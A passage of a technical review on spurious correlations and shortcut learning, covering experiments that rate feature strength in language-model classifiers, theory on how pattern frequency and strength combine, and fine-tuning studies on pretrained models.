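The training data are perfectly confounded, since a classifier can get every label right from either the language or the presence of code. Scimeca and colleagues had used the same design for images. The 37 features make 666 pairs, and 663 of them could fill all four cells. For each of these pairs, the researchers also trained on the opposite diagonal (English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests in all. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model.

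Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics. Passage lengths matched in the test cells but not in the training cells.

The researchers trained two main kinds of classifier on each grid. One was the model itself, fine-tuned by updating all its weights so that it answered X or Y after reading the passage. The other was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged. The main probe used activations averaged over the whole passage.

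They measured the outcome in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of one label against the other. The unit is the *nat*, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Even odds are 0 nats, and a probability of 95% is about 2.9 nats. For language against code, the margin is

D = ½ · [ln(P(X | Spanish prose) / P(Y | Spanish prose)) + ln(P(Y | English code) / P(X | English code))]

Each term is positive when the classifier gives the label that goes with the language. If it gives Spanish prose a 95% probability of X and English code a 90% probability of Y, the terms are 2.9 and 2.2, and D is about 2.6 nats. Averaging the two terms cancels any general tendency to answer X, because that tendency raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount.

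The researchers then gave each feature a single number, s, chosen so that for any two features A and B

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

The strengths work similarly to chess ratings. If language leads code by 3 nats and code leads lying by 5, language should lead lying by 8. Only the differences matter, since adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any prediction.

To test this, they left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing margin. The fit was 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for probes, where 1 is perfect. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. The results were also highly transitive. When A beat B and B beat C, A beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes, compared with 50% if winners were random.

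Language and leetspeak (which replaces letters with digits) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to catch such behaviour may therefore learn almost any other feature that differs between the two sets of examples instead. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, harmfulness became stronger relative to other features under fine-tuning, but the results were similar overall.

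### Why the learner matters

For probes, a short calculation explains why subtraction works. Let a be the difference in average activation between Spanish and English passages, and b the difference between code and prose. If the effects simply add up, the two training classes differ by a + b, and a strongly regularised probe will point roughly in that direction. Spanish prose lies at (a − b)/2 from the midpoint of the two classes, so its score is

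(a + b) · (a − b) / 2 = (|a|² − |b|²) / 2

The terms that involve both features cancel, leaving a quantity that depends on language minus one that depends on code. A feature's strength is therefore proportional to the square of how far it moves the average activations. The probes' measured strengths closely followed the size of this movement, even for unusual features such as the random string.

The calculation also shows why repeating a mark throughout a text differs from inserting it once. If a planted word changes the activations only at its own position in a 200-token passage, averaging makes its effect 200 times smaller and its strength, which is a squared quantity, 40,000 times smaller. In a real model, the word can also change the activations at later tokens, so the reduction is less extreme. A fine-tuned model can learn to detect the word wherever it appears, which may be why planted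 marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the activations would suggest.

The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.63, so a feature's strength depends partly on the training method. The probe ranking was almost the same for four other models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The fine-tuning ranking was somewhat less consistent, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92.

The researchers also tried making the losing feature more intense. For lying, they used passages in which every sentence was blatantly false. This moved the fine-tuned margin by about 3.7 nats on average, multiplying the odds by about 40, and the probe's by only 0.22 nats, multiplying them by about 1.25. With fine-tuning, the effect was largest in near ties, where it changed the winner 58% of the time. With the probe, the winner changed in only one of 663 contests.

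By the calculation above, doubling a feature's effect on the activations should quadruple its strength for a probe. The observed change was tiny, which suggests that ten lies move the averaged activations barely more than one does. An experimenter can therefore make a pattern far more obvious to a human reader without making it much stronger for the model. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model in the right direction but hardly affected the probe.

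### Counterexamples and the third cell

The researchers broke the perfect correlation by adding counterexamples from the two test cells, labelled according to the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, the results depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their fraction.

A likely reason is that extra aligned examples change little once a classifier is confident about them. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem describes a case where even a growing number of counterexamples fails, so the finding can't hold for every network, task and length of training.

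In another test, they added one whole cell of the grid, labelled by the weaker feature, and held out only the fourth. Suppose code is the intended feature and the third cell is English code, with label X. A rule based on language alone no longer fits the training data, but a rule based on code alone isn't the only one that does. *DiagViB-6*, an image benchmark from 2021, had already varied how much shortcut-breaking data the training set contained.

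| Passage | Label by code | Label X for "code or Spanish" |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish code (training) | X | X |
| English prose (training) | Y | Y |
| English code (training) | X | X |
| Spanish prose (test) | Y | X |

Both rules fit the three training cells perfectly but give different predictions on the fourth. A classifier can learn to use code where it has to and still rely on Spanish everywhere else.

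The third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats. That was enough to get the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, or odds of more than 300,000 to 1. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. The third cell barely helped when the competing feature transformed the whole text, as leetspeak does.

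### Where the ratings break down

For some pairs of features, the one the classifier learns depends on which diagonal it trained on, which wouldn't happen if each feature had one fixed strength. The fine-tuned model classified by mood after training on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, but by confidence after training on confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones. Sycophancy and hedging reversed in the same way. Reversals usually happened when the model's activations for the two features were correlated, but some correlated pairs didn't reverse, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Reversals almost never happened with probes, as the calculation predicts, since replacing b with −b leaves the result unchanged.

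When the features were closely matched, the model collapsed in about 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave nearly every passage the same label. The margin D can't detect this. If the model favours label X by 8 nats on every passage, one test cell contributes +8 and the other −8, so D is zero, as it would be if the model weighted both features equally. Accuracy on new passages from the two training cells would distinguish these cases. In other runs with closely matched features, the feature the model relied on more changed when the researchers retrained on the same data.

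The ratings also come from tests of two features at a time, whereas real datasets usually have many. When the researchers made six features vary together, probes and fine-tuning agreed less closely, and the two-feature ranking didn't carry over in any simple way.

An automated AI research system did much of the work, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The project's author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. The author's main worry is the generated passages, which received only spot checks. Accurate predictions on unseen pairs don't rule out errors in the passages, because if those for one feature also differed in some unnoticed way, the difference would affect all of that feature's contests and shift its rating consistently. Length, topic and paragraph layout each predicted the winner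 only about half the time, so none of them is likely to be causing such an error.

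## How frequency and strength combine

Suppose a model has to predict a label y, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, from two inputs. The core feature is a noisy reading x, which follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The spurious pattern is plus or minus and agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the noise in x. The best possible predictor adds up the evidence from the two inputs:

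log-odds that y is +1 = 2x ± 2.94

The 2x comes from comparing the heights of the two normal curves at x. The 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, and it takes the sign of the pattern.

On a conflicting example where y is +1 and the pattern is minus, the predictor is right only if x is above 1.47. Since x averages 1, the predictor fails on 68% of such examples. It fails on only 0.7% of aligned examples, so its overall error is 4%, compared with 16% for the core feature alone and 5% for the pattern alone. No other rule makes fewer mistakes overall, as long as new examples resemble the training data.

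If the variance of the core reading falls to 0.25, the core evidence becomes 8x while the pattern still contributes 2.94. Now x only has to exceed 0.37, and the error on conflicting examples drops to 10%, although the pattern is as frequent as before. For any variance σ² and agreement rate a,

error on conflicting examples = Φ(Lσ/2 − 1/σ), with L = ln(a / (1 − a))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t.

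| Agreement rate | Core variance 0.25 | Core variance 1 | Core variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 80% | 5% | 38% | 81% |
| 95% | 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 99% | 20% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Raising the agreement rate from 50% to 95% raises error by 8 points when the core feature is clear and by 52 points when its variance is 1. The predictor starts to get most conflicting examples wrong once the agreement rate reaches 99.97% in the first column, 88% in the middle column and 62% in the last.

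In log-odds, however, frequency and strength don't interact here. At an agreement rate of 95%, flipping the pattern changes the output by 5.9, whatever the variance. The same change reverses more predictions when the core evidence is weak.

The calculation also shows that a pattern deserves a weight of at most L. A perfectly readable pattern already reaches this maximum, so making it bigger or brighter doesn't justify more weight. Trained networks often give patterns more weight than this.

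### Model size and memorisation

Sagawa and colleagues varied nearly the same two quantities in their 2020 simulations. Each example had 100 core readings, centred on the label, and 100 spurious readings, centred on an attribute that was also +1 or −1. One setting was the agreement rate, which they call the majority fraction. The other was the spurious-to-core information ratio,

r = (variance of core readings) / (variance of spurious readings)

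By default, the researchers used 3,000 examples, 90% of them aligned, with a core variance of 100 and a spurious variance of 1. The average of 100 core readings then has a variance of 1, as in the calculation above, so a predictor that used only the core readings could reach 16% error in every group. A predictor could infer the attribute almost perfectly from the spurious readings. To change r, they changed only the spurious noise, so 16% error was still achievable using the core readings alone.

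The researchers trained logistic regression models on random transformations of the inputs and varied the number of transformations to change the model's size. They also weighted the four groups equally, so that the 300 conflicting examples counted as much in total as the 2,700 aligned ones. Under this weighting the attribute no longer predicts the label, and an ideal predictor would ignore it. Small models relied mainly on the core readings, but models large enough to fit every training example still relied on the attribute. When the researchers replaced the spurious readings with noise centred on zero, large models no longer did worse than small ones.

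Raising the frequency of the spurious pattern (the majority fraction) increased worst-group error in models of every size. Raising its strength (r) increased the error in large models but made little difference in small ones. A researcher who varied strength using only a small model would therefore conclude that it hardly matters.

The memorisation argument from Waterbirds explains much of this. In the default setting, a rule that uses only the core readings leaves about 480 of the 3,000 training examples to memorise, while a rule that uses only the attribute leaves 300. With equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples, the attribute rule would leave 1,500, so the core rule would require less memorisation. These counts are rough because a model also has to adjust its outputs on examples that it gets right only narrowly.

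To prove a version of this, Sagawa and colleagues used a linear model with one core reading, one spurious reading and many noise inputs. Each training example has nearly unique noise, so the model can memorise an example by putting weight on that noise without affecting other predictions. The squared size of the model's weights grows with the number of conflicting examples if it uses the spurious reading, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the core reading. Training without regularisation tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data.

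The theorem requires at least 2,000 aligned examples for every conflicting one, at least 100 conflicting examples, a core variance of at least 1 and an almost noiseless spurious reading. Under these conditions, a large enough model misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group. An equally weighted model with the same ratio of aligned to conflicting examples, unlimited data and no noise inputs misclassifies less than a quarter. The conditions are extreme, since they imply at least 200,000 aligned examples, but the same behaviour appears in simulations with much milder settings.

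It also appeared on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training images exceeded 60%. Weighting couldn't help the wide networks much because a model that fits every example fits it under any weighting. Discarding images until the four groups were equal in size did help, and a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The smaller set had no additional conflicting images, so the improvement must have come from having fewer aligned ones. In the feature-rating experiments on language models, by contrast, the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share.

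### Reliance when the core feature is perfect

As the core variance in the opening calculation approaches zero, the ideal predictor stops making mistakes on conflicting examples. A bird's appearance nearly always identifies its species, so noise in the core feature can't fully explain why networks use backgrounds.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly. To exclude other explanations for reliance on a misleading pattern, they also required that the core feature have the same distribution in training and testing, that the pattern be independent of it within each class and take only two values in training, and that the feature and pattern occupy separate inputs. Linear classifiers still relied on the pattern. In one test, the classifier had to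 separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and an added input agreed with the label at varying rates in training but always disagreed at test time. Test accuracy fell steadily as the training agreement rate rose from 50% to 100%.

Researchers have found two reasons models rely on misleading patterns, called geometric and statistical skews. The geometric skew concerns the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. On real images, these weights grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger sample includes harder cases. Fitting only the few examples that conflict with the misleading pattern therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole training set.

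Suppose that core weights of size 10 would fit the whole training set and core weights of size 2 would fit the conflicting examples alone. A model that uses only the core feature then has a squared norm of 10² = 100. If the model instead puts a weight of 1 on the pattern, aligned examples get a score of 1 from it and conflicting examples get −1. The core weights then have to raise the conflicting examples by 2, from −1 to 1, which requires a size of 4. The total squared norm is 1² + 4² = 17, provided that these core weights don't lower the score of any aligned example.

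If R is the size of the weights needed for the conflicting examples divided by the size needed for all examples, and the pattern is +1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

1 − 2√R ≤ weight on the pattern ≤ 1/R − 1

A higher agreement rate leaves fewer conflicting examples, which lowers R. When R is 0.01, the pattern's weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the pattern moves the score by at least 1.6, enough to reverse the prediction for an example whose score was 1. When R is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The theorem fixes the pattern's size, but size also matters, since a pattern ten times as large can produce the same score with a tenth of the weight.

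The statistical skew comes from the slowness of gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Suppose a dataset has only four distinct inputs, and the core feature and the pattern are each +1 or −1. In the smallest set of weights that fits this data, the pattern's weight is zero whenever the agreement rate a is below 100%. But at the start of training all examples have about the same loss, so the first update moves the pattern's weight 2a − 1 times as far as the core weight, or 0.9 times as far when a is 95%. Later updates shrink along with the loss, so correcting the pattern's weight takes an extremely long time.

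With the exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual logistic loss late in training, the pattern's weight settles at L/2, or 1.47 at an agreement rate of 95%, while the core weight grows roughly as the logarithm of training time t. The ratio of the pattern's weight to the core weight is therefore about 1.47 / ln t, which is 21% when t is 1,000 and still 11% when t is a million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the pattern's relative contribution shrinks in proportion to 1 / ln t in all their tasks without a geometric skew, and more slowly at higher agreement rates. In the four-input case, the pattern's remaining weight causes no errors at the original pattern size, but the classifier can make errors if the pattern is stronger at test time.

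One experiment isolated the statistical skew in neural networks by comparing two training sets. The first contained two copies of each image, one with an aligned pattern and one with a conflicting pattern. The second was made by duplicating the aligned copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change which weights fit the data, so the two sets differ only in statistical skew. Networks trained on the second set were more vulnerable to changes in the pattern, both on digits and on CIFAR-10.

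This separation helps explain why weighting and discarding examples worked so differently on CelebA. Giving conflicting examples more weight removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric skew unchanged, whereas discarding aligned examples reduces both.

### Patterns that are easier to extract

In the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, a stronger pattern was also more informative. Hermann and colleagues separated the two properties by varying a feature's availability independently of its predictivity, the share of training examples in which it points to the correct label. Availability is close to what research on language models calls extractability.

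Each synthetic example starts as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The core number's sign matches the label in 90% of examples, and the shortcut number's sign does so in between 50% and 90%. The researchers multiply each number by an amplification factor, spread it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and add the two results. Amplifying the shortcut adds no information, because anyone who knows the factor can divide by it, so an ideal classifier would behave the same at every level of amplification.

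They trained networks on a grid of shortcut predictivities and amplification ratios, averaged ten runs for each cell, and tested each network on 900 inputs that evenly covered the combinations of the two numbers. If a classifier agrees with the shortcut on a share A_s of these inputs and with the core feature on a share A_c, its score is

|2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|

A classifier that always follows the shortcut scores 1, and one that always follows the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus that of the optimal classifier for the same data. Suppose the features are equally predictive, so the optimal classifier scores 0. A network that agrees with the shortcut on 90% of inputs and with the core feature on 60% scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so its bias is also 0.6.

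When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for instance at 85% predictivity and an amplification ratio of 64. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Networks without nonlinear steps between layers had almost no bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

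They also analysed very wide two-layer networks mathematically. In a linear network, the output is equally sensitive to both features at any amplification. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the more influential feature is the one with the larger value of

amplification × distance of the class average from zero

This formula shows how much extra strength makes up for a lower frequency. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a class average of 1.28 and a predictivity of 85% to 1.04, so amplifying the less predictive feature by a factor of 1.24 would make up for the difference. At 60% predictivity, it would take a factor of 5.1. These numbers are only illustrative, because the proof assumes that examples within a class vary very little, whereas a predictivity of 60% or 90% requires a lot of overlap between classes. The difference in sensitivity appears only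 in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but doesn't show that it is large.

Tests on images provide better evidence about size. Hermann and colleagues drew a coloured circle and a coloured square in each image and enlarged the circle to as much as five times its original size. An 18-layer network relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew, and at four times the original size it did so even when the square's colour was more predictive.

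They then used Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% while varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell by much more than it would for an optimal classifier. To vary strength as well, they enlarged the birds, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred it or covered it with noise. Each change made networks rely more on the bird. These experiments took at least 500 training runs per type of change, and they come closest to a full grid of frequency and strength on photographs. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were still affected, but pretraining reduced their reliance on backgrounds.

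### How a learned pattern slows the core feature

These results are for networks at the end of training, but frequency and strength also matter at different times during training. Qiu and colleagues varied both using their rules, which multiply sets of +1s and −1s. They generated new examples throughout training, so the network had no fixed set of exceptions to memorise.

Strength matters most at the start of training. With n input numbers, each additional number in a rule cuts the initial training signal for that rule by a factor of roughly √n. An agreement rate of a multiplies the spurious rule's signal by 2a − 1. If n is 100 and the spurious rule multiplies two fewer numbers than the core rule, its signal starts out larger at any agreement rate above about 50.5%, so a simple pattern has an early advantage even when it is only slightly predictive.

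Frequency determines how much this head start costs. Once the network has learned the pattern as well as it can, it gives the label that the pattern suggests a log-odds of L, the same amount as in the opening calculation. It then assigns a probability of 1 − a to the wrong label on aligned examples and a on conflicting ones. Since the push towards learning the core rule is proportional to this probability, the average push is

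a · (1 − a) + (1 − a) · a = 2a(1 − a)

Without the pattern it would be ½. Learning the pattern thus reduces the push by a factor of 4a(1 − a).

| Agreement rate | Log-odds from the pattern, L | Remaining push towards the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 96% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 64% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 19% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 4% |

In the experiments, the time to learn the core rule barely changed up to a certain agreement rate and then rose sharply. The formula is smooth but has a similar shape, because the push falls by only 4% as the agreement rate rises from 50% to 60%, and by four-fifths as it rises from 95% to 99%. Even at 99% agreement, the networks eventually learned the core rule perfectly.

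They didn't necessarily forget the pattern. One group of neurons had learned the spurious rule and another the core rule, and at high agreement rates the first group kept its weights after the second had succeeded, even with regularisation. At 60% these weights shrank. The loss function explains the difference. If the core neurons contribute G to the score for the correct label, and the pattern adds S to it on aligned examples and subtracts S on conflicting ones, the average loss is

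a · ln(1 + e^(−G−S)) + (1 − a) · ln(1 + e^(−G+S))

When G is zero, the best S is L. As G grows, the best S falls only to L/2, the same limit as in the four-input example. This limit is 1.47 at an agreement rate of 95% but 0.20 at 60%. So a network that has fully learned the core rule can still lower its training loss slightly by using a highly predictive pattern.

Retraining only the last layer on balanced data removes this incentive, since L is then zero. Qiu and colleagues found that this retraining works mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious neurons. Methods like *Just Train Twice*, which use an early model's mistakes to find conflicting examples, need the pattern to be much easier to learn than the core feature. When the two were similarly complex, the network learned them at the same time, and the early model's mistakes identified the conflicting examples poorly.

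### The 2026 theory of training

Qiu and colleagues had to assume some of these stages in their proofs. LaBonte and Muthukumar later proved the outcome from start to finish for one case, in which the core rule combines two numbers and the pattern is a single number. Their proof assumes a wide two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained in the ordinary way, using small random starting weights, a small learning rate and large batches of new examples.

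The core rule and the pattern initially grow at similar exponential rates, but the pattern has a head start of about √d, where d is the number of inputs. The pattern then keeps growing until its log-odds reach L. The main theorem covers the extreme case where conflicting examples vanish as d grows. In that case, L is too large for the network to reach in the available training time, so the core rule stays suppressed.

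At a fixed agreement rate, the network can reach L, and the core rule then has a chance to catch up. For a simplified version with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the core weight, starting from a small value s₀, overtakes the pattern's after about

ln(√L / s₀) / (2a(1 − a)L)

units of time, where a unit is one training step divided by the learning rate. If s₀ is 0.01, this takes 18 units at an agreement rate of 95%, 59 at 99% and 404 at 99.9%. Their simulations of the full network agree, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also holds the complexity of the two rules fixed, so it covers only one level of relative strength.

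*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) instead uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an update on one example changes the outputs for all the others. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so we can divide what the network learns into independent directions, each learned at its own speed. The proofs cover linear networks trained with squared-error loss on data that form clusters, where one cluster might be landbirds on land.

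If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, a cluster that makes up a share π of the data and has its centre at distance m from zero has

learning speed = V + πm²

final contribution to the output = πm² / (V + πm²)

where V is the average variance within clusters. Share and squared distance multiply, so doubling a cluster's distance has the same effect as making it four times as common. The second formula has the same shape as the one for a rare pattern in Yang and colleagues' regression.

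The spread within clusters has opposite effects on the two quantities. Suppose two aligned clusters each contain 47.5% of the data and two conflicting clusters each contain 2.5%, all at distance 1.

| Variance within clusters | Learning speed, aligned and conflicting | Final contribution, aligned and conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.485 and 0.035 | 0.98 and 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.475 and 1.025 | 0.32 and 0.02 |

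With tight clusters, the network learns the common ones 14 times as fast as the rare ones but ends up fitting both nearly equally well. With spread-out clusters, it learns both at similar speeds, but their final contributions differ by a factor of 13. A pattern that dominates early in training may therefore matter little at the end, and vice versa.

The same analysis shows that margin maximisation, and therefore the geometric skew, can't be the only cause of reliance on shortcuts. Some correction methods penalise large outputs to stop the network from maximising its margins. The paper proves that as this penalty grows, a linear network approaches the solution for squared-error loss, which still favours the common clusters.

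The evidence is more limited for ordinary networks. Enlarging a patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels on images of digits made the label that the patch suggests align better with the fastest directions. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels aligned better with these directions than the true labels did. But those shortcut labels were chosen from trained networks' predictions, so that result is partly circular.

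### The same pattern on easy and hard examples

The analysis so far treats relative strength as one number for a whole dataset, but in the opening calculation the core reading varies between examples. At x = 2, it gives log-odds of 4 and leaves a 2% chance of the wrong label, so the pattern adds little information. At x = 0, it gives no information about the label, so the prediction depends entirely on the pattern.

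Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested whether this matters in training. They drew a line through the centre of 100 training images (2%) from one CIFAR-10 class, added the same line to test images of another class, and counted how many of those test images the network assigned to the first class. They chose the 100 images by training a network on the unaltered data and measuring its error on each image early in training.

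The network made almost none of these mistakes when the 100 easiest images had the line, even at the largest of three line sizes, but it misclassified nearly all of the test images when the 100 hardest images had it. The prevalence, agreement rate and line sizes were the same in both cases. Networks trained with the line on easy images relied on it early in training and later stopped, while with the hard images the reliance persisted or grew. Across the groups of intermediate difficulty, reliance rose faster than difficulty.

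They found something similar on CelebA, in a task where 10% of the men in the training set wore glasses and none of the women did. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of those men, starting with the easiest, didn't improve it. If only prevalence mattered, the second change would have helped far more.

A sweep that adds a pattern to randomly chosen images therefore averages over examples with very different effects. If only a few images are hard, two random choices of the same size could give different results. This may also help explain why very small numbers of altered images can matter, although Yang and colleagues didn't sort their images by difficulty.

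Mulchandani and Kim also compared a strong and a weak version of the pattern on randomly chosen images. The strong version caused 58.0% of the test images to be misclassified as the first class, and the weak version caused 13.76%. The strong pattern made almost all of the images that carried it easy to learn, so they stood out. Images with the weak pattern were spread evenly across the range of difficulty, so correction methods that look for unusually easy examples would miss them, even though the weak pattern caused many errors.

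Removing the hardest images from every class reduced reliance on the pattern, and the researchers didn't need to know which images contained it. This fails when the pattern is strong, because the hardest images are then mostly ones without it, so the researchers used group labels instead. This version reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds. The researchers varied both the line's size and the share of images that had it, but only one at a time.

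### What a full grid adds to two sweeps

In the mildest setting in the opening table, the agreement rate is 50%, the core variance is 0.25, and the error on conflicting examples is 2%. Raising only the agreement rate to 95% adds 8 points to the error, and raising only the variance to 1 adds 14. If these effects were additive, changing both would give an error of 24%, but the actual error is 68%. An experimenter who varied only one factor at a time would miss the extra 44 points.

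A grid would reveal this interaction. It would also show which combinations produce equal reliance, and therefore how much brighter a pattern must be to offset a given fall in its agreement rate. The feature-strength ratings from two-feature contests can't show this because they come from perfectly confounded data, which covers only one edge of the grid. Ye and colleagues' 25 combinations of core and spurious noise form a grid, but both axes change how often a feature matches the label.

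The boundary between high and low reliance may not be a straight line. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, amplifying a feature enough could outweigh its slightly lower predictivity. In the opening calculation, once the pattern is readable, only the agreement rate can increase its influence, and extra brightness makes no difference. A network might behave the first way in one part of the grid and the second way in another, and two sweeps that cross at a single point could easily miss the change.

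Each cell needs several runs and at least two measurements. In the opening table, frequency and strength would interact strongly if measured by accuracy on conflicting examples, but not at all if measured by the change in log-odds when the pattern flips. Reporting only one measurement could make them look inseparable or independent, depending on which one is reported.

The experimenter also has to choose a model size and a training length. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, strength mattered mainly in large models, so a small model would show little effect from varying it. Training length can move the boundary. Under LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified formula, with the same starting weight as before, the core rule overtakes the pattern within 18 units of training at agreement rates up to about 95%, and within 59 units at rates up to about 99%.

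## Fine-tuning experiments on pretrained language models

A network that starts from random weights has to learn both the misleading pattern and the core feature from the training set. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a great deal of text, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, builds on what it learned there. The model may learn to detect a particular word almost at once but need many examples to learn to detect whether a verb agrees with its subject. Pretraining has largely fixed the relative strength of the two features, so the experimenter can no longer set it by enlarging a circle or blurring a background. The evidence that separates the two features comes from conflicting examples in the fine-tuning data.

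### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether these two factors together predict which feature a model will use. *Extractability* is how easily a model can learn to detect a feature after pretraining. They measured it by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to send someone the labels for a set of sentences they already have.

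The labels go out in blocks. After each block, sender and receiver train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, and its predictions help to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so a guess costs 1 bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The total is low for a feature that the classifier learns from the first few blocks and high for one that takes many examples. The comparison between the two features is

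relative extractability = MDL(spurious pattern) / MDL(core feature)

A value above 1 means that the core feature is the easier one to detect.

Lovering and colleagues started with training sets in which half the examples had both features and a positive label, and the other half had neither feature and a negative label. They then introduced conflicting examples, which contain the pattern without the core feature and have a negative label, at rates of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. When conflicting examples replace a share p of such a set, three quantities change together:

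| Conflicting share, p | Prevalence, (1 + p)/2 | Agreement rate, (1 − p)/(1 + p) | Positive labels, (1 − p)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 98% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 82% | 45% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 25% |

The side effects are negligible at low percentages. At 50%, a model that labels every example negative is right three times out of four.

They first tried the design on a small network without pretraining that read sequences of ten numbers. The misleading pattern was the number 2 appearing anywhere in the sequence, which took about 400 bits to learn. The easiest core feature, the number 1 appearing anywhere, took 290 bits. The hardest, the first and last numbers being equal, took about 398,000 bits. This was more than the 200,000 bits that guessing every label would have taken, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted. With the easiest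 feature, the network made no errors on conflicting examples once they made up 0.1% of the data, or 200 sequences. With the hardest, it still failed on conflicting examples when they made up a large share of the data.

The main experiments fine-tuned pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The core feature was a rule of English, such as subject–verb agreement, and the misleading pattern was a property such as sentence length, tense or the presence of a certain word. There were 20 pairs of these features, with about 2,000 training sentences each. In one pair, the noun just before the verb was singular in every grammatical sentence. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" fits both the rule and the pattern. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the rule but keeps the pattern.

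For each pair of features, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest share of conflicting training examples at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99). The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the pattern, the smaller this share was. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The extractability of the core feature alone predicted the required share much less well. When the core feature was clearly easier to extract than the pattern, models learned the right rule even from training data with no conflicting examples.

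With only 20 pairs, a correlation of −0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.77 to −0.07, so the GPT-2 result is weak. The measure of evidence is also coarse, since the rates of 0.1% and 1% correspond to about 2 and 20 sentences, with nothing in between.

A subtler problem is that, in the sentence experiments, the core feature's extractability score reflects how fast the model learns the feature during fine-tuning as well as what pretraining left in it. Lovering and colleagues computed this score, the feature's MDL, by training a classifier to separate conflicting examples from aligned ones, with all of the model's weights free to change. This is close to the fine-tuning task with the pattern made uninformative. They note that the correlations don't establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature, and they suggest testing this by changing extractability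 through an intermediate round of training before fine-tuning.

### Changing the amount of pretraining

Researchers can also change what a model brings to fine-tuning by changing its pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

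Their test set, MSGS, pairs four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while the negative sentences have neither property. The test sentences have only one of the two properties and come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising sentences it has seen. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with counterexamples. In all, they did 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

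They scored each run by the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic labels. If the predictions are evenly split between the two classes and test accuracy is A, the score is 2A − 1. A model that always uses the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always uses the surface feature scores −1. A score near 0 is ambiguous, because the model may be mixing the two features or may have failed to carry either over to the new templates. To help distinguish these cases, they also tested models on sentences in the new templates for which both features gave the same answer.

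| Words in pretraining | With no counterexamples | Counterexamples needed to switch, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Mostly surface | More than 100 |
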